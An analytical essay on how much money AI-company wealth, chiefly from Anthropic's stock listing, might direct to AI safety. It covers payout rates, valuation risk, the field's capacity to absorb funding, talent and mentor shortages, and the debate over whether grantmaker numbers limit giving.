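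The Public Benefit Fund started with 5% of Anthropic's shares. Anthropic says in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) that its board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% above a baseline. TechCrunch reported that the baseline is the offer price, so the next addition could come at about $124.50 a share.

Anthropic owns the fund outright through a limited liability company. Unlike a private foundation, the company doesn't have to pay out 5% a year, and it has to disclose less, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) points out. Anthropic has not named any recipients.

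Little of this money can be donated soon. Most employees have to wait up to 180 days before selling or giving away their shares, although well-timed first-quarter results from the company could shorten that. The founders may have to wait a year for most of theirs. A donor who expects transformative AI three years after the listing would lose six months to a year of that time before making a grant.

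The delay gives other donors a reason to spend sooner, since an expected influx of money lowers the funding bar, just as short timelines do. In a July 2026 discussion, Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, argued that people who already have cash should probably spend it faster, because the coming money may fill many of the best funding gaps. Jeff Kaufman, a director at SecureBio, had reasoned the same way months before the listing.

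### Will the donors actually give it away?

In its filing for the listing, Anthropic describes its founders' promises as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, with no settled timing, amounts or recipients. David Callahan, who edits *Inside Philanthropy*, told Transformer that very rich people often give little in the early years because they are busy. He still expected Anthropic's founders to follow through eventually, but that is little reassurance to a donor who expects advanced AI soon.

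In July, Berger spoke with Rob Reich, a Stanford political theorist who has written critically about large-scale philanthropy. In the edited transcript, Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, Reich objects that even wealthy people have tended to give only 1% to 1.5% a year, far below Ransohoff's 10%. At 1.5%, her $370 billion would produce $5.6 billion a year instead of $37 billion.

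Reich worries especially about donor-advised funds, because the organisation hosting an account earns fees while the money stays invested. Fortune (2026) estimated that Americans hold over $300 billion in these accounts.

Berger thought 10% was "not a crazy assumption". As far as he knew, donor-advised funds pay out about 20% a year on average, much more than the typical private foundation. Reich accepted that industry reports show 15% to 20%, but pointed out that they don't break the figure down by account. An average of 20% could mean that every donor gives away a fifth of the balance, or that a fifth of the money leaves immediately while the rest sits untouched for decades.

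Reich's 1% to 1.5% is the share of their wealth that rich people give away, while Berger's 20% is the share paid out of accounts that hold money already given to charity. Reich's rate is therefore a better guide to the founders' $112 billion, which they still own, and Berger's to stock that employees have already moved into donor-advised funds. Ransohoff applies a single rate of 10% to both, which is probably too high for the founders in the first few years.

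Even 20% a year is slow for a donor who wants to spend quickly. An account that pays out a fifth of its balance each year and earns no returns would still hold about half its money after three years.

The OpenAI Foundation is giving even more slowly. It plans to give away at least $1 billion this year, less than 0.5% of its $220 billion stake. Because it is legally a public charity, it has no minimum payout. Berger suspects that it will eventually become a private foundation, in which case the 5% payout rule would require it to give about $11 billion a year at that valuation.

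However, Reich didn't think the estimate was necessarily too high, since many of these donors have short timelines and so a reason to give quickly. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy at the Urban Institute, similarly expects AI donors to feel more urgency than earlier industrialists did, although he could think of few technology executives who had "actually managed to empty the safe" (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). No earlier group of donors this rich expected to have so little time, so historical giving rates may be a poor guide to how quickly these donors will give.

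### How much would go to AI safety?

None of the estimates so far includes a figure for how much AI safety would get. Anthropic's staff have close ties to effective altruism, but effective altruists also fund malaria nets and farm animal welfare. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* describes Coefficient as a favourite of Anthropic executives, and Coefficient is sending about half of its 2026 giving to GiveWell's global health charities. Berger expects well under half of the new money to follow the advice of existing organisations like his.

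Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund may do little for AI safety. The company says it will keep safety research in-house because the research also has commercial value. Its main example of how the fund might be used is helping workers who lose out to AI. It has also ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving, which excludes some of AI safety groups' work to change the law.

Anthropic's giving so far offers a rough guide. Canelakes and TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* lists commitments totaling about $640 million. These include $200 million for research on jobs, $200 million with the Gates Foundation, $150 million for fellowships at nonprofits and $50 million for charities around San Francisco. Only $40 million, or about 6%, went to a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. Manifund expects the OpenAI Foundation to give $250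 million to AI safety in 2026, about a quarter of the $1 billion it plans to spend.

Some organisations refuse money from certain donors. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, refuses donations from AI companies and their executives, and from people it works with directly on major risk decisions. It has turned down other donations to protect its independence. Epoch AI accepts money from AI companies. Critics of the industry, such as PauseAI, were unlikely to get much from people whose wealth comes from Anthropic, according to Transformer.

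### If AI valuations fall

These totals are unstable. Transformer valued the founders' pledges at $37.8 billion in March 2026, based on a company valuation of $380 billion, and eight months later their value had roughly tripled.

The value of the pledged Anthropic shares can fall as quickly as it rose. The founders, employees and company have promised about 3 billion shares to charity, so each $1 change in the share price changes the value of those pledges by about $3 billion. The shares started trading at $111.50 on 19 November and closed at $87.64 two trading days later. That drop cut the paper value of the pledges by about $72 billion, or 45 times what the main AI safety funders expect to give this year.

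Selling the promised shares could itself push the price down. There are about three times as many of them as Anthropic sold in its record-breaking listing. Donors who want to sell most of them within a couple of years may not get the price these estimates assume.

A crash in AI shares would probably hurt the existing funders too. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and he and Cari Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025. In 2021, Todd advised smaller donors to hold investments that wouldn't fall at the same time as the big donors' fortunes. This is still sensible because the field now depends on AI companies instead of cryptocurrency.

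TNW also warns that if AI valuations fell, the budget for independent scrutiny of AI would shrink just as the case for scrutiny grew stronger. Whether the case would grow stronger depends on why valuations fell. If investors lost confidence because AI progress had stalled, transformative AI would probably be further away and the field would have more time. But if a price war or an accident caused the fall, the systems would be as capable as before and there would be less money to make them safe.

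If transformative AI is close, AI companies' shares may well rise sharply. Donors would then have the most money when they had the least time to spend it, and the overhang would be at its largest.

The clawbacks that followed FTX's collapse probably wouldn't be repeated if Anthropic failed. Kaufman argues that nobody would claw back money Anthropic's employees had already donated, because they earned their shares legitimately. A crash would cut off new grants but wouldn't affect those already made.

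### A low case and a high case

Replacing Ransohoff's Anthropic figures with those from the listing raises her total from $370 billion to about $470 billion. The table applies different assumptions to that sum:

| Case | Assets | Payout rate | All causes, per year | AI safety share | AI safety, per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | $235 billion | 1.5% | $3.5 billion | 5% | $0.18 billion |
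| Middle | $470 billion | 10% | $47 billion | 10% | $4.7 billion |
| High | $470 billion | 15% | $70 billion | 25% | $17.6 billion |

The low case assumes that AI valuations halve and that donors give at the top of Reich's historical range. The high case uses Ransohoff's more optimistic payout rate and assumes that AI safety gets roughly the same share as it does at the OpenAI Foundation. It assumes no further rise in valuations; if they doubled, its result would double too. The middle case's 10% share for AI safety is a guess.

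The high figure is about 100 times the low one, and the unknown payout rate is the largest source of that gap. In the low case, all of these donors together would give AI safety less than the OpenAI Foundation alone is expected to give it in 2026. The middle case is closer to what people in the field expect. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, predicted that grantmakers would soon direct more than $1 billion a year, and potentially several billion.

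At Forethought's cost per person, the funding would pay for about 560 people in the low case, nearly 15,000 in the middle case, and about 55,000 in the high case.

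## Absorptive capacity and what limits it

In the middle case above, donors with AI wealth would give AI safety enough each year to pay nearly 15,000 people. One common estimate is that the field had about 1,100 people in 2025. Absorptive capacity is the amount a field can spend in a year before the value of extra spending falls below a stated standard. For AI safety, it depends mostly on how many capable people the field can add and how soon.

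### Two meanings of the term

Business researchers and aid economists both talk about absorptive capacity, but they mean different things by it.

In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) defined the term as a firm's ability to recognise the value of new outside information, take it in and use it commercially. They argued that this ability depends mainly on what the firm's staff already know. In one experiment they cite, students who had already learned the programming language Pascal learned another language, LISP, much more effectively than students who started with LISP. Since knowledge builds on earlier knowledge, a firm that neglects a subject for long enough may never catch up. *Microfoundations of Internal and External Absorptive Capacity Routines* reports that more than 10,000 works cited the idea over the next 20 years.

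Aid economists apply the term to money. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Clemens and Radelet (2003) asked whether poor countries could make good use of the Millennium Challenge Account, a US programme that was expected to give $5 billion a year to perhaps 20 to 25 of them. By their definition, a country reaches its absorptive capacity when the return on additional aid falls to a minimum acceptable level.

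People who doubt that AI safety can absorb more funding use "absorptive capacity" as aid economists do, but Cohen and Levinthal's work helps explain why there is a limit. Newcomers learn safety research largely from people who already do it, so how many the field can train at once depends on how many experts it has.

### Turning it into a claim that can be checked

The minimum acceptable return in Clemens and Radelet's definition is what AI safety funders call a funding bar. The choice of bar can make a big difference. In one of the studies they review, Hadjimichael and colleagues looked at 31 countries in sub-Saharan Africa between 1986 and 1992, and estimated that aid affects economic growth as follows:

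effect on growth = 0.098 × aid − 0.002 × aid²

When aid is measured as a percentage of GDP, the percentage points of growth added by an extra point of aid are 0.098 − 0.004 × aid. This falls to zero when aid reaches 24.5% of GDP, which Clemens and Radelet call the saturation point. A donor who wants each extra point of aid to add at least 0.05 points of growth should stop at 12%. From the same evidence, this donor would put the countries' absorptive capacity at about half the saturation point.

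The claim that the field can't absorb more money is too vague to check unless it specifies a sum, a period and a standard that projects must meet. A better version would be "AI safety groups can't spend another $500 million in 2027 on projects that meet Coefficient Giving's bar." The period matters because money can remove some limits over time. For example, a programme that delivers medicines may not have enough warehouses this year, but aid can pay to build more.

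Clemens and Radelet expect absorption problems to show up as higher costs and weaker results from new projects. An AI safety funder could compare its latest grants with those from two years earlier to see whether grantees now pay more to fill similar jobs and whether new projects meet their goals less often. If a funder doubled its giving and found neither problem, the field's capacity was at least as high as the new level of spending.

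### How many people work on AI safety?

The estimate of 1,100 appears in *Safety Research & Resources*, a page on a machine-written wiki. It consists of about 600 full-time technical researchers and 500 people in governance and policy, and according to the wiki, the total is growing by 25% a year. The underlying analysis tracked organisations that describe their work as AI safety, so it misses academics and others who do similar work under another name. It can also overcount staff at institutes that also work on other subjects. The page also cites a higher estimate of several thousand people from 80,000 Hours, which includes more staff at AI companies and universities.

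The companies probably don't account for most of the difference. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) roughly estimated that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight, so perhaps a few hundred.

Even so, 1,100 looks too low. MATS, a fellowship that trains AI safety researchers, has 527 alumni, and MATS reports that 80% of those who graduated before 2025 work in AI safety or security. If the same is true of later graduates, this one programme has supplied about 420 people. Even after allowing for a year's growth, that would be roughly a third of the field, which seems implausibly high.

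The funding figures also suggest a larger field. The $1.6 billion that the main funders expect to give in 2026 would pay for about 5,000 people at Forethought's cost per person. This is weaker evidence, because some of the money is for later years and some will buy computing power. It seems most likely that the field employs a few thousand people. But even a field of 3,000 would have to grow fivefold to employ 15,000.

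### Experienced researchers

Many people want to join. For its summer 2026 programme, MATS received 2,203 applications and made 126 offers, an acceptance rate of 5.7%. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* breaks down the selection:

| Stage | Applicants |
| --- | --- |
| Applied | 2,203 |
| Passed the first screening | 1,991 |
| Reached review by mentors | 804 |
| Got a work test or interview | 519 |
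| Ranked by at least one mentor's group | 189 |
| Received an offer | 126 |

Language models did much of the early screening and scoring of MATS applicants. Mentors then ranked 189 people, 63 more than received offers, so MATS could probably have taken 50% more fellows without lowering its mentors' standard. This may understate the supply of good applicants, since mentors with few places have little reason to rank everyone they like.

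The direct cost of those 63 people would have been small. MATS gives each fellow a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing, which comes to $1.7 million for 63 fellows before housing, travel and staff. Finding people to supervise them is harder. MATS has about 100 mentors for each group of about 120 fellows.

Employers are short of supervisors too, as effective altruist organisations were in 2019. In late 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and found that even organisations with money mostly hired people who needed little supervision. These organisations also preferred candidates who had worked with a trusted colleague.

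Teichman's report summarises impressions, and MATS has an interest in the conclusion that the field needs more training. But the interviewees also criticised programmes like MATS, saying that three months is often too short to tell whether a fellow can work independently. Some large organisations also admitted that internal headcount rules had stopped them from hiring even when they clearly had room.

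A junior researcher takes about a year to train. The main MATS programme lasts 12 weeks, and MATS's *Summer 2026* describes a funded extension of another 6 to 12 months, which accepts about 80% of the fellows who apply. Becoming a mentor takes longer, though it is hard to say how much. The wiki gives the field's median experience as two to five years, so someone who starts now would need that long to match a typical member today, and probably longer to match a senior researcher. A donor who expects transformative AI in three years can't count on many new mentors from this year's fellows.

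AI may be making the shortage worse. Teichman's interviewees found that senior engineers could spot and correct bad code from AI tools, while juniors often accepted it. They expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years and demand for good judgment to rise. If they are right, a programme that trains many more junior researchers will add less capacity than you would expect from the number it trains.

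The reported careers of MATS graduates are encouraging, but they don't show how much capacity the programme adds. MATS also surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 responses. Its table shows between 83% and 100% of respondents from each cohort at AI safety organisations, but its written summary of the same survey gives 50% to 80% or more. MATS warns that successful alumni were more likely to respond. Neither the survey nor the separate 80% figure shows how many fellows would have found similar jobs without MATS.

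### Managers, founders and operations staff

The field also needs some people who don't have to start out as AI safety researchers. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026), based on a conversation with MATS's co-executive director Ryan Kidd, lists several jobs that are hard to fill.

Research managers, for example, need good interpersonal skills, management experience and some familiarity with the research, but they don't have to be great researchers. Kidd thinks project managers and executive coaches can do the job well. There are already many of them outside the field, so training them should take much less time than producing a senior researcher. The difficulty is partly that most people who care about AI safety would rather do research than manage it.

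The field also lacks executives. According to 80,000 Hours, someone who has managed and expanded a team of more than 30 could help a leading safety organisation even without much AI experience. Management experience like this takes many years to gain, but a safety group can hire someone who already has it, if it can persuade them to leave a successful career.

Operations staff run an organisation's hiring, finances, events and offices. An organisation can usually hire an accountant or lawyer from another industry within a normal hiring period, but someone who runs a research fellowship needs to know the field. 80,000 Hours thinks people neglect operations jobs because they seem less exciting than working directly on the problem. There is little public data on the number of suitable candidates.

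Evidence on founders is also thin. 80,000 Hours says there is plenty of room and money for new organisations, particularly for-profit companies working on AI security and interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI models). MATS says about 10% of its alumni have co-founded active AI safety start-ups, and alumni have started more than 30 initiatives. It added a track for founders and field-builders in autumn 2026. The new track may lead to more funding applications within months, but it will take years to find out how many of the new organisations are any good. They will also compete with existing groups for researchers and managers, so new founders alone can't expand the field very far.

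Finally, someone has to judge all these projects, and 80,000 Hours warns that a shortage of grantmakers could delay much of the new money by years.

### When the US doubled its medical research budget

The US government ran a near-experiment in fast research spending when it raised the annual budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), its main funder of biomedical research, from about $14 billion in 1998 to $27 billion in 2003. After adjusting for the rising cost of biomedical research, the increase was 66%. Spending then almost stopped growing, and by 2007 inflation had reduced its real value to 10.9% below its peak.

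In *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, Freeman and Van Reenen (2009) found little clear evidence that the doubling of the NIH budget increased scientific output. The number of biomedical papers from American labs kept growing at a steady rate. Biology and medicine received a larger share of the basic research budget, but their share of American scientific articles didn't increase. Jacob and Lefgren compared scientists who narrowly won an NIH grant between 1980 and 2000 with those who narrowly missed one, and found that winning had only a small effect on how much they published.

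Freeman and Van Reenen think the NIH probably got less research for its money than it would have with a slower increase. The evidence doesn't prove that the money was wasted. Nobody knows how many papers American labs would have published without the doubling, and counting papers ignores their quality. Some of the scientists who narrowly missed a grant may also have found money elsewhere, which would make the effect of winning look smaller.

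One explanation for limits on absorptive capacity is that disruption rises faster than the size of the expansion. Suppose the disruption from opening new labs equals the square of the number opened that year. Opening ten labs in one year would cause 100 units of disruption, while opening two a year for five years would cause 20 in total.

Much of the cost in biomedicine fell on young scientists. Senior scientists ran the labs, and junior researchers with doctorates, known as postdocs, did much of the hands-on work. During the doubling the number of postdocs rose quickly, while the number of scientists leading labs barely changed. When the budget stopped growing, more people were competing for fewer grants. The table combines Freeman and Van Reenen's figures for first-time and previously funded applicants for the NIH's main type of research grant:

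| | 1998 | 2003 | 2006 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Applications | 20,483 | 24,702 | 29,221 |
| Awards | 6,266 | 7,450 | 6,061 |
| Success rate, first-time applicants | 21.3% | 20.5% | 14.7% |
| Success rate, previously funded applicants | 35.0% | 35.1% | 23.6% |

By 2006, the NIH was making fewer of these awards than before the doubling, and scientists were submitting 43% more applications. Some were sending in several proposals because they feared having to close their labs. Sampat (2023), in *Doubling Down*, describes the overall effects as "mixed, at best" and notes that annual budgets had pressured officials to award the money quickly.

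In AI safety, as in biomedicine, junior researchers are much easier to add than people who can lead them. AI safety funding is also growing faster than the NIH's budget did during its doubling, when it rose by about 11% a year in real terms. The main AI safety funders expect to triple their giving in 2026. If the cost of expansion rises as steeply in AI safety as in biomedicine, much of this money will go on disruption caused by rapid growth.

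But the case for growing slowly is weaker when time is short. In the lab example, opening all ten labs at once gives 30 lab-years of research over the first three years, two and a half times the 12 from the gradual plan. Over ten years the advantage shrinks to 25%, because both plans have ten labs for most of the period. Freeman and Van Reenen accept in *Be Careful What You Wish For* (2008), a shorter version of their analysis, that a sharp increase is sometimes better. A donor who is confident in short timelines could reasonably pay the extra cost.

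If that donor turns out to be wrong, the people who joined the field will have to look for work when the money runs out. Freeman and Van Reenen suggest that research institutions set aside part of each grant to support researchers if budgets level off. This would suit AI safety, whose funding depends heavily on the share prices of a few companies, although it would leave some of the money unspent when a donor wants it used quickly.

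### When research money raises salaries

Extra research money can also go to the people who would have done the research anyway. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, pointed out that most research spending goes on salaries. The number of trained scientists changes slowly, so when the government spends more, employers bid up the pay of existing scientists.

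Goolsbee tested this with wage data from the Current Population Survey, a large US household survey. Government research spending raised the pay of scientists and engineers significantly, especially in defence-related fields such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Postrel, in *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*, adds that mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, whose work had little to do with defence, didn't get the same increases. A general rise in engineers' pay is therefore less likely to explain the result.

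Goolsbee concluded that conventional estimates of how well research spending works might be 30% to 50% too high. By Goolsbee's numbers, a predicted gain of 100 units of research would really be between 67 and 77, so most of the expected benefit would remain.

Higher pay also makes research more expensive for employers who receive no government money, so public spending can displace private research. ITIF's *Five Free Market Myths About Increasing Federal Research Funding* (2021) cites evidence of the opposite effect, including a study in which each extra dollar of publicly funded research led to another 27 cents of private investment. Both could be true, because public discoveries may give companies more to work on, and some of the 27 cents may just pay for the higher salaries that Goolsbee found.

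In AI safety, the effect of extra funding on pay probably varies a lot by job. The field employs a tiny share of all software engineers and accountants, so it could hire many more without much effect on their pay. Far fewer people can lead a safety research group. If several newly funded organisations compete for the same person, they raise that person's pay without adding to the field's research. One organisation can appear to absorb money well while others lose staff to it, and a funder can detect this only by looking at total employment across the field.

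A raise can still increase safety research if it keeps a researcher from leaving for unrelated work at an AI company, or brings one back. Goolsbee's result also depends on a supply of scientists that barely responds to pay, and supply responds more as people have time to retrain. Raises are therefore likely to take the largest share of new money in the first few years, when a donor with short timelines most wants more research.

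### Diminishing returns to foreign aid

Clemens and Radelet reviewed eight studies of aid and economic growth. The samples ranged from 31 to 111 countries, and the data came from various years between 1970 and 1997. All eight found that each extra dollar of aid added less growth than the one before. In most of them, the effect of an extra dollar reached zero when aid was between 15% and 45% of GDP.

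Clemens and Radelet deliberately chose eight studies that found aid had a positive effect on growth and that tested whether the effect changed with the amount of aid. Other research found no link between aid and growth. None of the eight studies had set out to find a saturation point, so Clemens and Radelet treated the range as a rough indication.

The limit also depended on how well a country was run. In one set of estimates, by Collier and Dollar, a country with a World Bank policy score of 2 out of 6 would reach saturation with aid at about 19% of GDP. A country with a score of 4.5 would reach it at about 43%. Mozambique received aid worth close to 60% of its GDP just after its civil war and later grew strongly, although that doesn't show that every dollar helped.

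The percentages themselves mean little for AI safety, since a nonprofit that runs entirely on grants has no equivalent of GDP. The reasons why countries struggle to absorb aid are more useful. Clemens and Radelet describe four:

- **Economic side effects:** A large inflow of money can push up prices and the exchange rate, which hurts exporters. The nearest equivalent in AI safety is the rise in salaries that Goolsbee described.
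- **Weaker institutions:** Aid projects can hire talented officials away from the government. In the same way, a well-funded new safety group may recruit from an established one.
- **Scarce inputs:** A health programme may run short of doctors or warehouses, or of a senior official's time. This is what most aid workers mean by absorptive capacity, and it closely matches the shortage of mentors in AI safety.
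- **Donors' own demands:** Some countries hosted more than a thousand visits from aid missions in a year, each of which took up officials' time. An AI safety group that applies to several funders has a milder version of this problem.

Funders could fix the last of these themselves, by sharing an application form or accepting one another's investigations.

Clemens and Radelet also used simulations to estimate how many countries should share the $5 billion. Giving it all to the two best-run countries would overwhelm them, while spreading it too widely would send money to countries that used it badly. They found that 30 or even 40 of the poorest countries could share it without greatly reducing its average effect. They concluded in their working paper, *The Millennium Challenge Account*, that the amount of money alone was unlikely to overwhelm most of the countries if donors delivered it well.

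AI safety funders face a similar choice between larger grants to the best groups and more grants to weaker ones. But they have fewer good options for spreading the money, because no large, capable AI safety organisation is still without a grant. India and Bangladesh, by contrast, could take large sums because they already had governments, clinics and hundreds of millions of people in need.

### Why malaria can absorb billions

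On 30 November 2026, Coefficient Giving announced another $3.5 billion for the programmes that GiveWell recommends. Of this, $1.5 billion is for GiveWell's usual grants in 2027 and $2 billion is for malaria over two years (Reid, 2026, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*).

At Forethought's cost per person, $1 billion a year would employ about 3,200 AI safety staff, nearly three times the 1,100 in the wiki's count. Malaria programmes can use that much with far less growth in specialist staff, because they spend heavily on goods that factories already make and health workers already know how to use. One recent grant of $62.6 million will provide more than 16 million insecticide-treated nets in Nigeria, at less than $4 each, including distribution campaigns. A funder can double the number of people protected by buying twice as many nets, at least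 until it runs out of places that need them.

Channels for distributing the money also already exist. Some of the $2 billion will go through the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which has long worked with national malaria programmes. Net campaigns are also easier to check than open-ended research, as Todd accepted in 2015.

Others think global health could use far more money. *Putting the AI Windfall to Work* (2026), a series from the think tank Center for Global Development, includes a post arguing that donors could spend $50 billion a year effectively. That is about 30 times what the main AI safety funders expect to give in 2026.

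Global health still needs time to absorb money. Reid expects more funding to lower the value of GiveWell's marginal grants, and says grantees must plan, hire and expand into new regions before they can take much larger sums. Coefficient committed $1 billion to GiveWell's recommendations for 2026, but by the end of November it had funded only 30 grants worth $373.4 million, though some large grants may have been due in December. The new malaria money is partly meant to build ways to spend much larger amounts later, including from other donors.

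## Whether a shortage of grantmakers is the limit

Several AI safety funders think a shortage of grantmakers limits their giving more than a lack of money does.

Hazell, who spent two and a half years as a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, guessed in March 2026 that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time people worldwide were investigating and recommending AI safety grants. Hazell spent about 20 minutes on the guess and had low confidence in it. Adding programme leaders and advisers raised the figure to 70 to 90. If 30 to 60 people handled the $1.6 billion that the main funders expect to give in 2026, each would handle an average of $27 million to $53 million.

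Muehlhauser made the strongest version of the claim in May 2026, in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. Muehlhauser wrote that a new AI grantmaker at Coefficient would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. Without that hire, the money would usually stay in an account for another year. Muehlhauser added that dozens of philanthropists hoped to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety within several years, but that very few people could advise them.

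At Forethought's cost per person, $30 million pays for about 95 people for a year. Ten new grantmakers each giving out that much would have to find about 950 people to fund, as many as in eight cohorts of MATS fellows, unless much of the money went on computing power or higher pay. So even if Muehlhauser is right about grantmakers, hiring more of them helps only if there are enough people to fund.

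Coefficient Giving's hiring announcement from the same spring gives a lower average of at least $10 million a year per grantmaker. That average also covers teams working on biosecurity and training, which may explain the gap. Both figures count all the money a grantmaker handles, but one more hire would increase giving by less than that, because colleagues would probably have made some of the same grants.

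Most people who make this argument have something to gain from it. Muehlhauser was recruiting, and Hazell was about to join another funder, the Astralis Foundation. 80,000 Hours reports hearing the same complaint from other major funders, but the article's author used to work for Coefficient, which is 80,000 Hours' main funder. Kim (2026), in *What’s wrong with grantmaking?*, mentions developing a course for new grantmakers. *We’re building grantmaking.ai*, which calls grantmaker capacity the field's biggest bottleneck, advertises a platform meant to relieve it. They may still be right, since outsiders can't see which proposals go unread, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because they have similar interests.

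### When one team tripled

The best evidence for a shortage comes from Coefficient's technical AI safety team. Jake Mendel, one of its grantmakers, wrote in *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving* (2025) that the team had tripled its headcount in a year and had three grant investigators. Its grants had grown from $40 million in 2024 to more than $140 million in 2025. Mendel said the team thought the distribution of impact per dollar had stayed about the same, which would mean it had funded about three times as much of both excellent and marginal work.

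The claim about quality is based on the team's own judgement. Mendel gave no scores and no comparison of old grants with new ones. The people who judged the grants had also chosen them, and many of the grants were too recent to have produced much.

Besides hiring, the team also published an open call for proposals in 21 research areas in February 2025. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) credits this call with helping to raise technical grants from $46 million to $157 million, slightly above Mendel's totals. The team changed its approval process for the call to move faster. Berger also thought better AI models had made experimental safety research more tractable. It's hard to say how much of the growth would have happened with one investigator instead of three.

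Still, the team more than tripled its giving, and the people closest to the grants saw no drop in quality. This suggests that technical AI safety had room for more money in 2025.

The letter puts the number of technical grants in 2025 at more than 200. A simple formula shows how staff numbers affect a funder's giving:

money given = grantmakers × grants per grantmaker × average grant

For the technical team, this is roughly 3 × 67 × $780,000, or $157 million. Each investigator handled more than one grant a week, unless colleagues from other teams helped. To double its giving, the team could double any one of the three numbers.

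In 2026, Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, which it calls its largest AI safety grant ever. The grant is larger than the technical team's total giving in 2025. The number of grantmakers limits how many projects a funder can examine, but it doesn't set a fixed limit on how much the funder can give.

### Why creating new organisations takes more time

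Passive grantmaking means waiting for applications and judging them, while active grantmaking means deciding what project should exist and looking for someone to run it. Muehlhauser expected most of the staff time added by the 2026 hiring round to go into active grantmaking and the strategy work behind it, at least on his team. Coefficient had closed an open call for AI governance proposals to free up staff for this work.

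An active grant starts with research into what the field lacks. Muehlhauser's examples included a credible scorecard for AI companies and more specialised outside auditors. The grantmaker then outlines an organisation that could fill the gap and searches for a founder, who often has a good job already. If someone agrees, the grantmaker helps them get started. Grantmakers also spend time on some searches that end without a grant.

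Renewing a grant takes much less work than making a first one because the funder already knows the group. Suppose a grantmaker has 400 hours to spare. Ten renewals at 40 hours and $5 million each would move $50 million, while one new organisation might take all 400 hours and start with a $2 million grant. But if colleagues would have approved the renewals anyway, the grantmaker has added almost nothing, whereas the new organisation wouldn't otherwise exist. If it grows, it may later use $10 million a year and need only a 40-hour renewal.

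Coefficient Giving reports a similar experience. Many of its best grants became possible only after its staff recruited a founder, and the results were far above its funding bar. However, this work can take a long time to produce results. Coefficient's first grant to the programme that became MATS was $250,000 in 2019, when the programme was a student side project. The first cohort had five fellows, and MATS needed several more years to reach cohorts of about 100, which is too long for a donor who expects transformative AI in three years.

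Some founders can start faster, as the 12-day approval for Tsimerman's institute suggests. In a smaller example from Mendel, the researcher Jason Gross asked for $10,000 for computing, and Mendel encouraged a bigger plan. After a few conversations, Gross and Rajashree Agrawal received $1 million and then founded Theorem, a company that works on proving software correct. They told Mendel that they probably wouldn't have tried something so ambitious without the grant.

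These are success stories that a recruiter chose to tell. Hazell admitted that many of the best examples were too sensitive to publish, so readers had to take them on trust. In the comments on Muehlhauser's post, Buhl, who had done some work incubating new organisations, was sceptical for a different reason. Buhl argued that it's hard to convey a vision to someone else, and that people talented enough to carry it out are often already doing something equally good. Buhl's rule of thumb was that founding one organisation yourself usually does more good than getting others to found a couple.

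### Groups that could use more money now

The blogger Scott Alexander couldn't see why a lack of grantmakers would leave money unspent. In a comment on Muehlhauser's post, he named five organisations that could each absorb another $10 million: Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell. He called the list a quick proof of concept and thought the extra spending would do some good by Coefficient's own standards.

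Another commenter pointed out that Coefficient had already funded almost all of the five, most of them within the past year. Muehlhauser declined to discuss specific groups. Besides the general reasons described earlier (the funding bar, the wish for other donors and the queue for investigation), he said Coefficient couldn't re-examine every grantee every few months.

The queue and the lack of time for re-examination support Muehlhauser's claim. If Coefficient hasn't had time to check whether the five groups can use another $50 million, one more grantmaker could be very valuable, but so could a quick phone call. If the groups fall below the bar, more grantmakers wouldn't help them. 80,000 Hours also warns that funders may have passed over an unfunded project for good reasons they haven't made public.

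Alexander's other example was the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which sometimes hires him as a recommender. Its part-time recommenders study applications for a month or two and then direct millions of dollars to groups that seem good and underfunded. Alexander argued that Coefficient should be able to do the same if this works, and that SFF is doing harm and should stop if it doesn't.

Even if all twelve of SFF's recommenders worked full-time for two months, they would do only two person-years of work. The $64 million that SFF expects to give would then be $32 million per person-year, about what Muehlhauser expects from a new full-time grantmaker. The comparison favors SFF, because its permanent staff also do some of the work and some of the money may not have gone through the recommenders. Many of its grantees had also received Coefficient grants, so someone had already investigated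 them.

Muehlhauser replied that, as far as he knew, nearly all SFF grants came from applications, while Coefficient's new hires would mostly create projects. He also knew of private information that counted against some SFF grantees, and wondered whether grantmakers with more time would have funded them. This is a reasonable defence of hiring for active grantmaking, but it doesn't explain why Coefficient couldn't also use part-time recommenders to clear its queue of existing grantees.

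Part-time staff also take time to hire, because a funder has to spend nearly as long assessing someone's judgement for two months of work as for a permanent job. Another commenter, Larks, suggested that Coefficient could take the easier step of telling SFF which groups it had rejected on merit and which it hadn't had time to examine.

### Twenty-eight workers per grantmaker

Marcus Abramovitch used rough arithmetic in the same comments to question whether there is a shortage. He took about 1,400 people working on AI safety and 50 grantmakers, which gives 28 workers for each grantmaker. If an average organisation has ten staff, each grantmaker looks after about three organisations. Many of the 1,400 work for governments or companies and don't need grants. Abramovitch thought a grantmaker should be able to handle more than three organisations, especially as many grants are renewals.

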